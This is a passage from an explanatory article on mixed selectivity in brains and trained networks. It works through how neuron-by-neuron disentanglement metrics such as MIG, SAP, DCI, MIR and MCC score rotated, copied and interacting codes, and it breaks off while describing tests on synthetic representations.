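# Mixed selectivity in trained networks and the limits of neuron-by-neuron disentanglement metrics

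## What is mixed selectivity?

A neuron has mixed selectivity when its activity depends on more than one property of the input. For example, a unit in an image-recognition network might become more active for squares and also for red objects, and the firing rate of a cell in a monkey's frontal cortex might depend on both the picture the animal has just seen and the task it is about to perform. The term comes from neuroscience. In machine learning, it is relevant to disentanglement, the effort to build networks whose internal activity keeps the separate properties of the input apart. Many disentanglement scores reach their maximum only when each neuron responds to a single property, so a network whose neurons mix properties can score close to zero even when a weighted sum over the whole layer recovers each property without error. Whether such a network counts as disentangled depends on the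 definition, which matters because people want disentanglement mostly in the hope that it will help a network handle inputs it was not trained on.

### Activity as a point in space

A layer of $N$ neurons represents each input as $N$ numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in activity space, a space with one axis per neuron. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) arranges the data from an experiment as a matrix. Each row holds one neuron's responses to all the conditions, and each column holds the whole population's response to one condition, which is one point in activity space. Much of the dispute over disentanglement is about whether to read this matrix by rows or by columns.

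Latent factors are the properties that vary from input to input, such as shape, colour or position. If only an object's colour changes, the point representing it moves along a line, which gives the direction for colour. Some factors need more than one direction. Position on a screen, for example, has a horizontal and a vertical part. The directions for one factor together span its factor subspace.

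To find out whether a layer carries a factor, researchers usually train a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts the factor from the layer's activity. The probe multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds the products and, for a yes-or-no factor, compares the sum with a threshold. The threshold defines a flat boundary in activity space, with the points classified as "yes" on one side. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) uses one probe on the activity inside a proposed subspace and another on the activity outside it. If the subspace contains all the layer's information about the factor, the second probe should fail.

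A rotation is an orthogonal change of coordinates. It turns the whole cloud of points and preserves every distance and angle, but it changes each neuron's role because the neuron axes stay fixed. If $Q$ is the rotation, $w$ a probe's weights and $r$ the representation, then $(Qw)^\top (Qr) = w^\top r$, so a probe with rotated weights gives the same outputs as before. The next layer of a typical network also starts by taking weighted sums, and rotating its weights in the same way leaves those sums unchanged.

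Compositional generalisation is correct performance on combinations, unseen in training, of factor values. For example, a network trained only on red squares, red circles and blue squares generalises compositionally if it correctly handles the first blue circle it sees.

### Pure, linear and nonlinear mixing

Take two binary factors: shape $s$, which is $+1$ for a square and $-1$ for a circle, and colour $c$, which is $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. Whatever a neuron does with the four possible inputs, one formula fits its responses exactly, since four coefficients are enough for four numbers:

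$$r = b + \alpha s + \beta c + \gamma\, sc$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, $\alpha$ the effect of shape, $\beta$ the effect of colour and $\gamma$ the interaction, the extent to which the effect of shape depends on the colour. The kinds of selectivity are then:

- pure: $r = b + \alpha s$ (or $r = b + \beta c$), one factor only;
- linear mixed: $r = b + \alpha s + \beta c$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both different from zero;
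- nonlinear mixed: any neuron with $\gamma \neq 0$.

The review *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinctions and describes how to classify real neurons, whose responses are noisy. Researchers fit a regression that predicts a neuron's firing rate from the chosen variables, then add products of those variables. If the products significantly improve the prediction on held-out data, the neuron mixes the variables nonlinearly.

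Two neurons are enough to show the difference in geometry. The table gives the activities $(r_1, r_2)$ for each input under three arrangements.

| Input | Aligned square: $r_1 = s$, $r_2 = c$ | Rotated square: $r_1 = (s-c)/\sqrt{2}$, $r_2 = (s+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | With interaction: $r_1 = s$, $r_2 = c + \tfrac{1}{2}sc$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1.5) |
| Blue square | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | (1, −1.5) |
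| Red circle | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (−1, 0.5) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (−1, −0.5) |

In the aligned square, the sides run parallel to the neuron axes and both neurons are pure. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes both neurons linear mixed. Neuron 1 is now zero for both the red square and the blue circle, so that value identifies neither shape nor colour. Yet $r_1 + r_2$ equals $\sqrt{2}\,s$ and $r_2 - r_1$ equals $\sqrt{2}\,c$, so two linear probes with perpendicular weights recover both factors perfectly. The interaction term bends the square into a trapezium, which no rotation can undo. The two square stimuli are then three units apart and the two circles only one.

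These labels depend on the variables chosen. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. It is mixed with respect to those two variables but could be unmixed with respect to the value of the action. Authors also use the terms differently. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) count additive mixing as pure selectivity. In *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) reserve "mixed selectivity" for the nonlinear kind. They also warn that some neurons that look pure may be mixed neurons that have not been tested with enough variables.

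### The prefrontal recordings

Tye and colleagues trace the idea of mixed selectivity to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning network whose middle layer had random connections to its inputs and therefore mixed them. The name appears in *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics* (Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues, 2010), a theoretical study of networks that follow context-dependent rules. In their model, neurons had to respond to combinations of a stimulus and an internal state. Random wiring produced such neurons, and a randomly wired network needed on average only three times as many neurons as one designed for the purpose.

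*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) made the term common. It analyzed recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, the monkey saw two objects in succession and had to remember the objects and their order for a recognition or recall test. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two kinds of test gave 24 conditions. Many neurons responded to combinations of these factors. One, for instance, fired for a particular object in first position, and fired more strongly when the coming test was recognition.

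The next analysis removed the ordinary selectivity from the data by adding noise to each neuron's responses, so that its average response no longer differed between, say, recognition and recall trials, while the differences between individual conditions survived. A linear decoder reading the whole population could still tell the two kinds of trial apart, using information in the pattern of interactions across cells. Its accuracy was at chance early in the trial and rose as the monkey had more to remember.

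They also estimated dimensionality, the smallest number of axes needed to locate all the points. The 24 conditions can be sorted into two groups in about 16.8 million ways, and the number of these sortings that a linear classifier can carry out grows exponentially with the dimensionality. When they enlarged the population by resampling the recorded cells, the estimate rose to the maximum of 24. The estimate for a simulated population of pure neurons stayed below 8.

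The most cited result is that dimensionality fell in recall trials that the monkey got wrong, although a decoder could still identify both remembered objects as well as on correct trials. Subtracting the nonlinear part of every neuron's response removed the difference in dimensionality between correct and wrong trials, but subtracting the linear part did not. This evidence is correlational because the experimenters did not manipulate the mixing, but *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, a later study of mice, reports a similar pattern. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the relevant combination of cues on error trials.

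### What interaction adds, and what it costs

If every neuron in a layer is pure or linear mixed, we can collect the neurons' coefficients into vectors and write the representation as $r = b + s\,a + c\,d$. The four points then lie in a plane, however many neurons there are. Kaufman and colleagues note that linear mixing of $V$ variables gives $V$ dimensions. An interaction adds a further term $sc\,g$, and if the vector $g$ points out of the plane, the four points become the corners of a tetrahedron. This takes at least three neurons, which is why the trapezium in the table stays flat. When there are more variables to combine, the neurons must also have different interactions, because a thousand neurons with the same interaction add no more dimensions than a single neuron.

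The standard test case is exclusive-or (XOR), in which the readout must output "yes" for red squares and blue circles and "no" for blue squares and red circles. No linear readout can do this when the four response points form a square. The two "yes" points sum to the same vector as the two "no" points, so any weighted sum of the responses has the same total over each pair. It therefore cannot be above a threshold for both points in one pair and below it for both points in the other. Adding a third neuron with $r_3 = sc$ solves the problem, because the readout can use that neuron alone. Without it, XOR is the only grouping of the four points that a linear readout cannot separate, up to swapping "yes" and "no". Tye and colleagues point out that as the number of points grows, the groupings that need high dimensionality become the majority.

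Linear mixing keeps the direction for shape the same for every colour, but interaction tilts it, so a readout trained on one colour can fail on another. For example, we can train a probe to tell squares from circles on red objects only, placing its boundary halfway between the two red points and perpendicular to the line joining them, and then test it on blue objects. The probe classifies both blue objects correctly in the aligned square and also in the rotated square, since rotation preserves distances and angles. In the trapezium, it misclassifies the blue square as a circle. In the tetrahedron with $r_3 = sc$, both blue points lie exactly on the boundary, so the probe cannot classify them.

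The size of this loss depends on the strength of the interaction. If the third neuron is $r_3 = \gamma\, sc$ with $\gamma$ smaller than 1, the blue points fall on the correct sides again. The four points still form a tetrahedron and XOR is still solvable, but with less room for noise. Real recordings can look like this. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) could decode almost every two-way grouping of the task conditions from one monkey's prefrontal neurons. Decoders for a few variables, including cue shape, also generalised across conditions.

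Sensitivity to noise is a less certain drawback of nonlinear mixing. Kaufman and colleagues list it as one, but allow that the extra space between points can also protect a readout. Johnston and colleagues analysed this protective effect for neurons that each respond to one specific combination of feature values. For two features, such as shape and colour, switching from single-feature neurons to combination neurons doubles the squared distance between the closest pair of points for the same amount of activity. In many of the cases they studied, decoding errors fell by orders of magnitude.

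Brains may also move from one regime to the other. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys, starting from their first session of learning that an XOR of colour and shape predicted a reward. Early on, selectivity was randomly distributed across colour, shape and their interaction. Weeks later, the population's activity had become lower-dimensional. Colour and shape were harder to decode, but the XOR was not, and neurons had shifted towards responding to the XOR alone. Those neurons have nonlinear mixed selectivity for colour and shape, but nearly pure selectivity for the XOR rule that predicted the reward. This result limits what we can infer from the 2013 recordings, which came from animals with a different training history. High dimensionality may be specific to early learning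 or to tasks that keep changing.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the internal parts of a trained network do, call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several features. Polysemanticity and mixed selectivity describe much the same observation in different terms. Mixed selectivity refers to a few variables that the experimenter has chosen and that usually take some value on every input, and the concept distinguishes additive mixing from interaction. Polysemanticity usually refers to an open-ended list of features, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Most of these features are absent from any one input, and many are unknown in advance.

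Superposition is a claim about how a layer stores its features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes it as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. In the usual model, each feature has a direction, and the representation is the sum of these directions weighted by the features' values. Since a space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, additional features must overlap with others, and a readout along one direction is affected by the features that overlap with it. For example, three features can share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, with a positive value, the readouts along the other two directions are negative, and setting negative readouts to zero recovers all three values exactly. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel,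 and the representation is the same as if none were active. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

Both superposition and rotation can make neurons polysemantic. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with the rotated square. After a 45-degree turn, every neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions remain perpendicular and turning back restores the original code. They therefore define superposition by whether feature directions overlap and a decoder can recover the features, rather than by how single neurons respond. Mixed neurons in a trained network do not by themselves show that the network had too few dimensions.

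### The puzzle

Early machine-learning work on disentanglement looked for one factor per neuron, so that changing an object's colour would change the activity of one unit and leave the others unchanged. Neuroscientists have often used the word more broadly. Fascianelli and colleagues call a representation disentangled when shape and colour lie along perpendicular directions of a square. Kaufman and colleagues compare linear mixed populations to disentangled representations because both keep variables in distinct subspaces and generalise in similar ways. The square aligned with the neuron axes meets both definitions, but the rotated square meets only the broader one.

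The narrower idea does not fit some trained networks well. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports that about 21.6% of the units in a recurrent network trained on a context-dependent task with colour and motion stimuli were selective for both the task rule and the sensory stimulus. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, studied networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their summed input is negative, on a task where the right answer depended partly on context. Gradient descent favoured hidden units that served several contexts at once, because sharing units reduced the error fastest, and adding contexts or layers strengthened this tendency. The resulting representations were orderly and reusable, though neither modular nor disentangled in the strict sense. A neuron-by-neuron score penalises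 such a network for its mixing, as it would the rotated square, from which two weighted sums recover shape and colour exactly.

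## How do neuron-aligned metrics score a representation?

Neuron-aligned metrics require the true factor values for every input, so researchers mostly use rendered images whose shape, colour and position they set. They run the images through the network, record each neuron's activity and, for most metrics, fill in a table with one row per neuron and one column per factor. Each entry measures how strongly that neuron depends on that factor. The metrics differ in how they measure this dependence and in whether they compare entries within a row or within a column.

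### Why researchers wanted readable units

Many of these metrics come from work on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. During training, a penalty pulls the numbers towards independent normal distributions. A variant called the β-VAE gives this penalty extra weight, in the hope that each unit of the compressed layer will represent one property that a person could name.

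The usual check was a latent traversal. A researcher encodes one image, changes a single unit in small steps while holding the others fixed, and looks at the rebuilt images. If the unit represents only the orientation of a chair, the chair turns and nothing else changes. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) used traversals to find 15 attributes of faces in a network they had trained on unlabelled photographs. However, a traversal always moves along a neuron axis, so if the directions for two factors run diagonally to the axes, it changes both factors at once.

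Traversals are also hard to use for fair comparisons. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, considered them useful for spotting failures but too slow and subjective for ranking training methods, because someone would have to inspect many images from many training runs. A score computed from known factors doesn't require this inspection.

Researchers had other reasons to want one factor per unit. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, expected that users could ignore the units that encode an irrelevant factor, making the representation insensitive to it, or change a factor's units to intervene on it. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, point out that if any group of neurons may represent a factor, the number of groups to search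 grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Ten neurons form 1,023 groups. These benefits mostly go to people who read or edit units one at a time.

### Modularity and compactness

"One neuron, one factor" can mean that a representation is modular, with each neuron encoding at most one factor, or that it is compact, with each factor encoded by only one neuron. These names come from *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018). *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) calls the same two properties disentanglement and completeness. According to Mahon and colleagues, the original definition of disentanglement required only modularity, but common metrics and latent traversals also assume compactness.

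Researchers disagree about whether compactness is desirable. Ridgeway and Mozer give the example of an object's orientation. A single neuron that stores the angle puts 1° and 359° at opposite ends of its range, although the two orientations look almost the same. Two neurons that store the sine and cosine keep them close together, but this representation is less compact. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of the metrics, also consider modularity more important than compactness, since many useful factors, such as a speaker's identity, have several parts. Mahon and colleagues prefer to require both modularity and compactness, because a factor spread over several neurons is harder to find and interpret.

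Two small codes show that a representation can have some of these properties without the others. Let shape $s$ and colour $c$ again be $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally common.

- The copied code has three neurons, $r_1 = s$, $r_2 = s$ and $r_3 = c$. It is modular but not compact.
- The shared code has one active neuron, $r_1 = 2s + c$, and one silent neuron. The active neuron takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, so its activity identifies both shape and colour. The code is compact but not modular.

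### MIG and SAP

The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced, starts from the mutual information $I(r_i; v_k)$ between neuron $i$ and factor $k$. This is the number of bits by which knowing the neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about the factor. The initial uncertainty is the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$, which is one bit for a binary factor with equally common values. For each factor, the calculation takes the most informative neuron, subtracts the mutual information of the runner-up, divides by the entropy and averages over the $K$ factors:

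$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(r_{\text{best}};v_k)-I(r_{\text{second}};v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

MIG lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if, for every factor, one neuron determines the factor's value and no other neuron carries information about it. In the copied code, the gap for shape is $1-1=0$ and the gap for colour is $1-0=1$, so MIG is 0.5.

Chen and colleagues say the subtraction is meant to enforce alignment with the axes. If a factor lies diagonal to the axes, several neurons each carry some information about it, and the gap shrinks. They report that MIG is low "when even just two variables are not axis-aligned" and regard such misalignment as a sign of entanglement.

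But MIG detects mixing only through this side effect. In the shared code, the active neuron carries one bit about each factor and the silent neuron carries none, so both gaps are 1 and MIG is 1, even though the only active neuron is mixed. A companion score, MIG-sup, detects this case by taking the gap within each row, between the two factors that a neuron carries the most information about. Averaged over active neurons, MIG-sup is 1 for the copied code and 0 for the shared code.

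The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score of Kumar and colleagues also subtracts the runner-up, but it uses a different measure of dependence. For each neuron and each continuous factor, a linear regression predicts the factor from that neuron alone. The table entry $S_{ik}$ is the regression's $R^2$, the share of the factor's variance that the prediction explains. For categorical factors, the entry is the accuracy of a simple classifier. The score is then

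$$\mathrm{SAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(S_{\text{best},k}-S_{\text{second},k}\right)$$

With $R^2$ entries, SAP is 1 if each factor is perfectly linearly related to one neuron and uncorrelated with all the others. The copied code scores 0.5, as it does on MIG. If we treat the binary factors as numbers, the active neuron in the shared code explains 80% of the variance in shape and 20% of the variance in colour, so this code also scores 0.5, the average of the two. Kumar and colleagues concede that a low SAP does not rule out good disentanglement, since two neurons may encode the same factor and nothing else.

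Mutual information captures curved relationships, but it is harder to estimate. Carbonneau and colleagues explain that most implementations sort the activities into bins and count them, so the result depends on the number of bins.

### MIR and the modularity score

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) needed a score that would not penalise several neurons for coding the same factor, because their theory of when neurons become selective for single factors does not limit how many neurons may share one. For instance, replacing one neuron with four copies, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weight, leaves the output unchanged because $4 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. The energy cost, which is the sum of squared activities, also stays the same because $4 \times (\tfrac12)^2 = 1$. Some factors, such as location, also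 need more than one dimension.

Their mutual information ratio (MIR) uses the same table as MIG but works along the rows. For each active neuron, it divides the largest mutual information by the sum over all factors. It then averages these ratios and rescales the result:

$$q_i = \frac{\max_k I(r_i;v_k)}{\sum_k I(r_i;v_k)}, \qquad \mathrm{MIR} = \frac{\bar q - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

MIR is 1 if every active neuron is informative about only one factor, and 0 if every active neuron is equally informative about all factors. All three neurons in the copied code have a ratio of 1, so MIR is 1. If we copied the colour neuron too, MIG would fall from 0.5 to 0, but MIR would stay at 1. Whittington and colleagues used MIR for their own networks but reported MIG on a standard set of rendered shapes so readers could compare the results with earlier work.

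Bianchi, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Disentanglement and Compositionality of Letter Identity and Letter Position*, chose MIR for a similar reason. They argued that a network can recombine letters and positions even if several neurons extract the same information, so a metric should not penalize copies. They trained β-VAEs on 11,904 images of strings made of the letters A and B, from one to five letters long, to test whether the networks separated a letter's identity from its position in the string. They then selected the networks with the best trade-offs between MIR and reconstruction error. Most of these could rebuild strings at unseen places in the image, but they failed on unseen combinations of letter and position. For example, when no training string had a B in fifth place, the networks tended to draw an A there. The argument for ignoring copies is reasonable, but this experiment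 does not test it, because the networks did not separate letter from position.

The modularity score of Ridgeway and Mozer also works along the rows of the mutual information table. It compares each neuron with an ideal neuron that has the same information about its best factor, $k^*$, and none about the others. The score for neuron $i$ is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{k \neq k^*} I(r_i;v_k)^2}{(K-1)\, I(r_i;v_{k^*})^2}$$

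and the score for the representation is the average over neurons. Like MIR, it is 1 for a layer of pure neurons and 0 for neurons that are equally informative about every factor. In between, the squares make it more lenient. A neuron with 1 bit about shape and half a bit about colour has a modularity of 0.75, but it would contribute only 0.33 to MIR.

Neither score measures whether the neurons cover all the factors. If every neuron encoded shape and none encoded colour, both scores would be 1. Ridgeway and Mozer therefore report modularity together with explicitness, the accuracy of linear probes on the whole layer.

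### DCI, computed by hand

Eastwood and Williams proposed separate scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). They first train a separate probe to predict each factor from all the neurons, then extract from it the importance $R_{ij}$ of neuron $i$ for predicting factor $j$. They used two kinds of probe. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, and a neuron's importance is the absolute size of its weight. The random forest is an average of many decision trees, and a neuron's importance is the share of the trees' decisions that use it.

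The next step is to measure how evenly the importance is spread. For disentanglement, each row is divided by its sum to give shares $P_{ij}$. With $K$ factors, the score of neuron $i$ is one minus the entropy of its shares:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

The logarithm to base $K$ makes the entropy 1 when the neuron is equally important for all factors. The overall score is an average over neurons, weighted by each neuron's share of the total importance, so silent neurons don't affect it. Completeness uses the same calculation on the columns, but with the number of neurons as the base of the logarithm and an unweighted average over factors.

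Suppose that three neurons have the following importances for two factors. Each column already sums to 1.

| | Shape | Colour | Share of total importance | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Completeness | 0.49 | 0.49 | | |

Neuron 1 matters only for shape, so its shares are 1 and 0, its entropy is 0, and its score is 1. Neuron 2 has shares of one half each, which gives the maximum entropy of 1 and a score of 0. Neuron 3 matters only for the other factor, so it also scores 1. Overall disentanglement is the weighted sum of these scores, $0.375 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.375 \times 1 = 0.75$.

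The shares for the completeness of shape are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Their entropy to base 3 is $0.75 \times 0.262 + 0.25 \times 1.262 = 0.51$, so the completeness of shape is $1 - 0.51 = 0.49$. Colour has the same shares in reverse order, so overall completeness is also 0.49.

If the probe divides the importance of shape equally between the two copies in the copied code, disentanglement is 1, and completeness is $1-\log_3 2 = 0.37$ for shape and 1 for colour, for an average of 0.68. Unlike MIG, completeness also depends on the number of copies. Carbonneau and colleagues found that, in codes of eight neurons, completeness computed with a random forest fell from 0.7 with two copies of each factor to 0.4 with four, while MIG was 0 in both cases.

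Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) prove in *DCI-ES* that if disentanglement and completeness are both 1 and there are as many neurons as factors, the importance matrix has a single 1 in each row and column. Each neuron then matches exactly one factor.

The choice of probe can change the scores considerably. Eastwood and Williams tested four methods on 200,000 images of a teapot with varying orientation and colour. The ordinary VAE scored 0.67 for disentanglement with the lasso and 0.86 with the random forest. The lasso also tends to keep one of two identical neurons and discard the other, so Carbonneau and colleagues found a completeness of 1 for codes full of copies. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticises the use of entropy. If a neuron captures one factor well and all the others slightly, its many small shares can add up to a large entropy. In the paper's example,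 a representation with such neurons scores only 0.6.

Informativeness is the probes' prediction error. With an ordinary linear probe, it does not depend on alignment, because the probe's weights can rotate with the layer. Eastwood and Williams note that when a method can recover the factors only up to an arbitrary rotation, informativeness is still valid but disentanglement and completeness are not. But a random forest splits on one neuron at a time, so in practice it may predict a factor less accurately when the factor lies diagonal to the neuron axes.

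Eastwood and colleagues later added two scores, one for the size of the representation and one for explicitness, which measures how simple a probe can be and still predict the factors well. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies this extended version to features that interpretability methods extract from networks.

### The mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is common in research on identifiability, the study of when a training method is guaranteed to recover the true factors. The guarantee usually allows the factors to come back in a different order and on a different scale, so the metric has to ignore both. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, describe the calculation. It takes the absolute correlation between every factor and every neuron, and then finds the one-to-one matching $\pi$ of factors to neurons with the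 highest average:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\operatorname{corr}\left(v_k, r_{\pi(k)}\right)\right|$$

MCC computed with Pearson correlation is 1 if each factor has its own neuron whose activation is a linear function of that factor. With Spearman's rank correlation, the function only has to always increase or always decrease.

Neurons outside the matching have no effect on the score. In the copied code, one copy of shape is unmatched and MCC is 1. In the shared code, the active neuron can match only one factor. It is matched to shape, with a correlation of 0.89, and colour is matched to the silent neuron, so MCC is 0.45.

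Mahon and colleagues also recommend one-to-one matching for metrics based on mutual information. MIG and similar metrics select the most informative neuron for each factor separately, so they can select the same neuron for more than one factor. In one VAE trained on rendered shapes, a single neuron was the most informative about both size and colour.

Their other objection applies to all metrics that compare neurons with factors one pair at a time. If a factor is the exclusive-or of two neurons, each neuron alone carries no information about it, but the two together determine it. If another neuron also encodes the factor, these metrics detect that neuron but miss the second copy held jointly by the pair. Mahon and colleagues therefore propose neuron knockout, which removes the neuron matched to a factor and measures how much accuracy a nonlinear probe loses when it predicts the factor from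 the remaining neurons. A small loss means that the other neurons also carry the factor.

### The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores

Two older metrics don't use a table. For the β-VAE score, researchers choose a factor, generate pairs of images that share its value and differ at random in everything else, and average the absolute differences in each neuron's activity. A linear classifier then predicts from these averages which factor was held fixed, and its accuracy is the score. Kim and Mnih object that a representation can score well even if its factors are spread over combinations of neurons, and that accuracy can reach 100% even when the network has failed to separate one of the factors. For their replacement, the FactorVAE score, researchers also hold one factor fixed, but they record only which neuron varies least relative to its usual spread. They link each neuron to one factor by majority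 vote, and the score is how often the least variable neuron is linked to the fixed factor.

### The metrics side by side

The table compares the metrics on the two small codes. The DCI values assume a random forest that divides importance equally between copies. Averages over neurons exclude the silent neuron.

| Metric | Main requirement for a high score | Copied code | Shared code |
|---|---|---|---|
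| MIG | each factor in one neuron | 0.5 | 1 |
| SAP | each factor in one neuron, linearly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DCI completeness | each factor in one neuron | 0.68 | 1 |
| MIR | at most one factor per neuron | 1 | 0 |
| Modularity score | at most one factor per neuron | 1 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | at most one factor per neuron | 1 | 0 |
| MCC | a separate neuron for each factor; spare neurons ignored | 1 | 0.45 |
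| FactorVAE score | a different least variable neuron for each factor | 1 | 0.5 (chance) |
| β-VAE score | a distinguishable pattern of differences for each factor | 1 | close to 1 |

The β-VAE score is high for the shared code because the active neuron differs by 1 on average between two images with the same shape and by 2 between two images with the same colour. With enough pairs of images, a classifier can tell these averages apart.

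Metrics also disagree about trained networks. Chen and colleagues trained 200 β-VAEs and looked for the one on which MIG and the β-VAE score differed most. It ranked above 75% of the others on the β-VAE score but above only 26% on MIG. Its position factors were not aligned with the axes, and two neurons carried rotation, one mirroring the other. Chen and colleagues count both as faults, but a mirrored pair is a fault only if the representation has to be compact. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 β-VAEs with different settings on each of two image sets and ranked them by each metric. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of metrics gave roughly opposite rankings.

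## What happens to the scores when neurons mix factors?

Take two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let two neurons encode them as a rotation by an angle $t$:

$$r_1 = z_1\cos t - z_2\sin t, \qquad r_2 = z_1\sin t + z_2\cos t$$

At 0 degrees, each neuron copies one factor. At 45 degrees, both neurons depend equally on both factors, as in the rotated square of shape and colour. Neuron 1 has a squared correlation of $\cos^2 t$ with factor 1 and $\sin^2 t$ with factor 2, and for neuron 2 the two values swap. The layer loses no information at any angle, since $z_1 = r_1\cos t + r_2\sin t$ and $z_2 = r_2\cos t - r_1\sin t$ hold exactly. The scores change all the same:

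| Score | 0° | 10° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | 1 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| DCI disentanglement, with absolute regression weights as importances | 1 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0 |
| FactorVAE score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (chance) |
| $R^2$ of a linear probe on both neurons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mixing lowers SAP in two ways, by equal amounts. The best neuron explains only $\cos^2 t$ of a factor's variance, and the metric then subtracts the $\sin^2 t$ that the second-best neuron explains. At $t = 30$ degrees, SAP is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$.

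MCC falls without any subtraction, because its matching pairs each factor with a single neuron, whose correlation with the factor is $\cos t$. A rotation of two independent factors can't produce an MCC below 0.71, though that score may look respectable. With four factors spread evenly over four neurons, the score would be 0.5.

For DCI, the regression works perfectly and gives weights of $\cos t$ and $\sin t$. The score drops when the calculation turns these weights into shares and takes their entropy. At 30 degrees the weights are 0.87 and 0.5, the shares are 0.63 and 0.37, and the entropy is 0.95 out of a possible 1, which leaves a score of 0.05. Entropy climbs steeply as soon as a neuron stops being pure, so a turn of only 10 degrees lowers the score by 0.61. Using squared weights as importances would raise the score at 30 degrees to 0.19.

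The FactorVAE score hardly changes when neurons mix factors, because it depends only on which neuron varies least when one factor stays fixed. A neuron can mix factors heavily as long as it leans towards one of them. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* gives an example with three neurons, the first of which is $0.5z_1 + 0.4z_2 + 0.5z_3$. The other two are just as mixed, and the code still scores 1.

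MIG has no single value here, because the entropy of a continuous factor depends on the bin width. For binary factors, a slight rotation can lower MIG from 1 to 0. If $t$ is 10 degrees and shape and colour are $+1$ or $-1$, neuron 1 takes the four values ±1.16 and ±0.81. Each value corresponds to one combination of shape and colour, so with narrow bins the neuron carries a full bit about each factor. Neuron 2 does too, so the gap between the two neurons is zero for both factors. Noise or wider bins would make the four values harder to distinguish, and MIG would fall less.

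In some cases the angle is arbitrary. If the factors are Gaussian, $r_1$ and $r_2$ have the same joint distribution as $z_1$ and $z_2$ at every angle. Eastwood and Williams point out that a method given only linear combinations of such factors cannot determine the rotation. Two training runs could then end at 0 and 30 degrees by chance and receive DCI scores of 1 and 0.05.

### Tests on codes with known structure

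Rotation is only one of the things that can move these scores. Joshi and colleagues looked for others in research on identifiability, where 25 of the 62 papers they reviewed relied on MCC, nine on $R^2$ and two on DCI. Instead of training networks, they built representations from the factors by formula, so that any error had to come from the metric. They used nine types, shown here for two factors:

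| Type of representation | Example |
|---|---|
| Aligned, linear | $2z_1,\ -z_2$ |
| Aligned, nonlinear | $\tanh z_1,\ z_2^3$ |
| Linearly mixed | two different weighted sums of $z_1$ and $z_2$ |
| Missing factors | $2z_1$ only |
| Copies | $1.3z_1,\ -0.7z_2,\ 0.9z_1,\ -1.5z_2$ |
| Aligned neurons plus mixed extras | $\tanh z_1,\ z_2^3,\ z_1z_2$ |
| Linearly mixed, with extra neurons | four different weighted sums of $z_1$ and $z_2$ |
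| A separate group of neurons for each factor | $\sin z_1,\ \cos z_1,\ \sin z_2,\ \cos z_2$ |
| Noise | random numbers unrelated to the factors |

Most tests had five factors and 1,000 samples, averaged over five random seeds. Others ranged from 50 to 10,000 samples.

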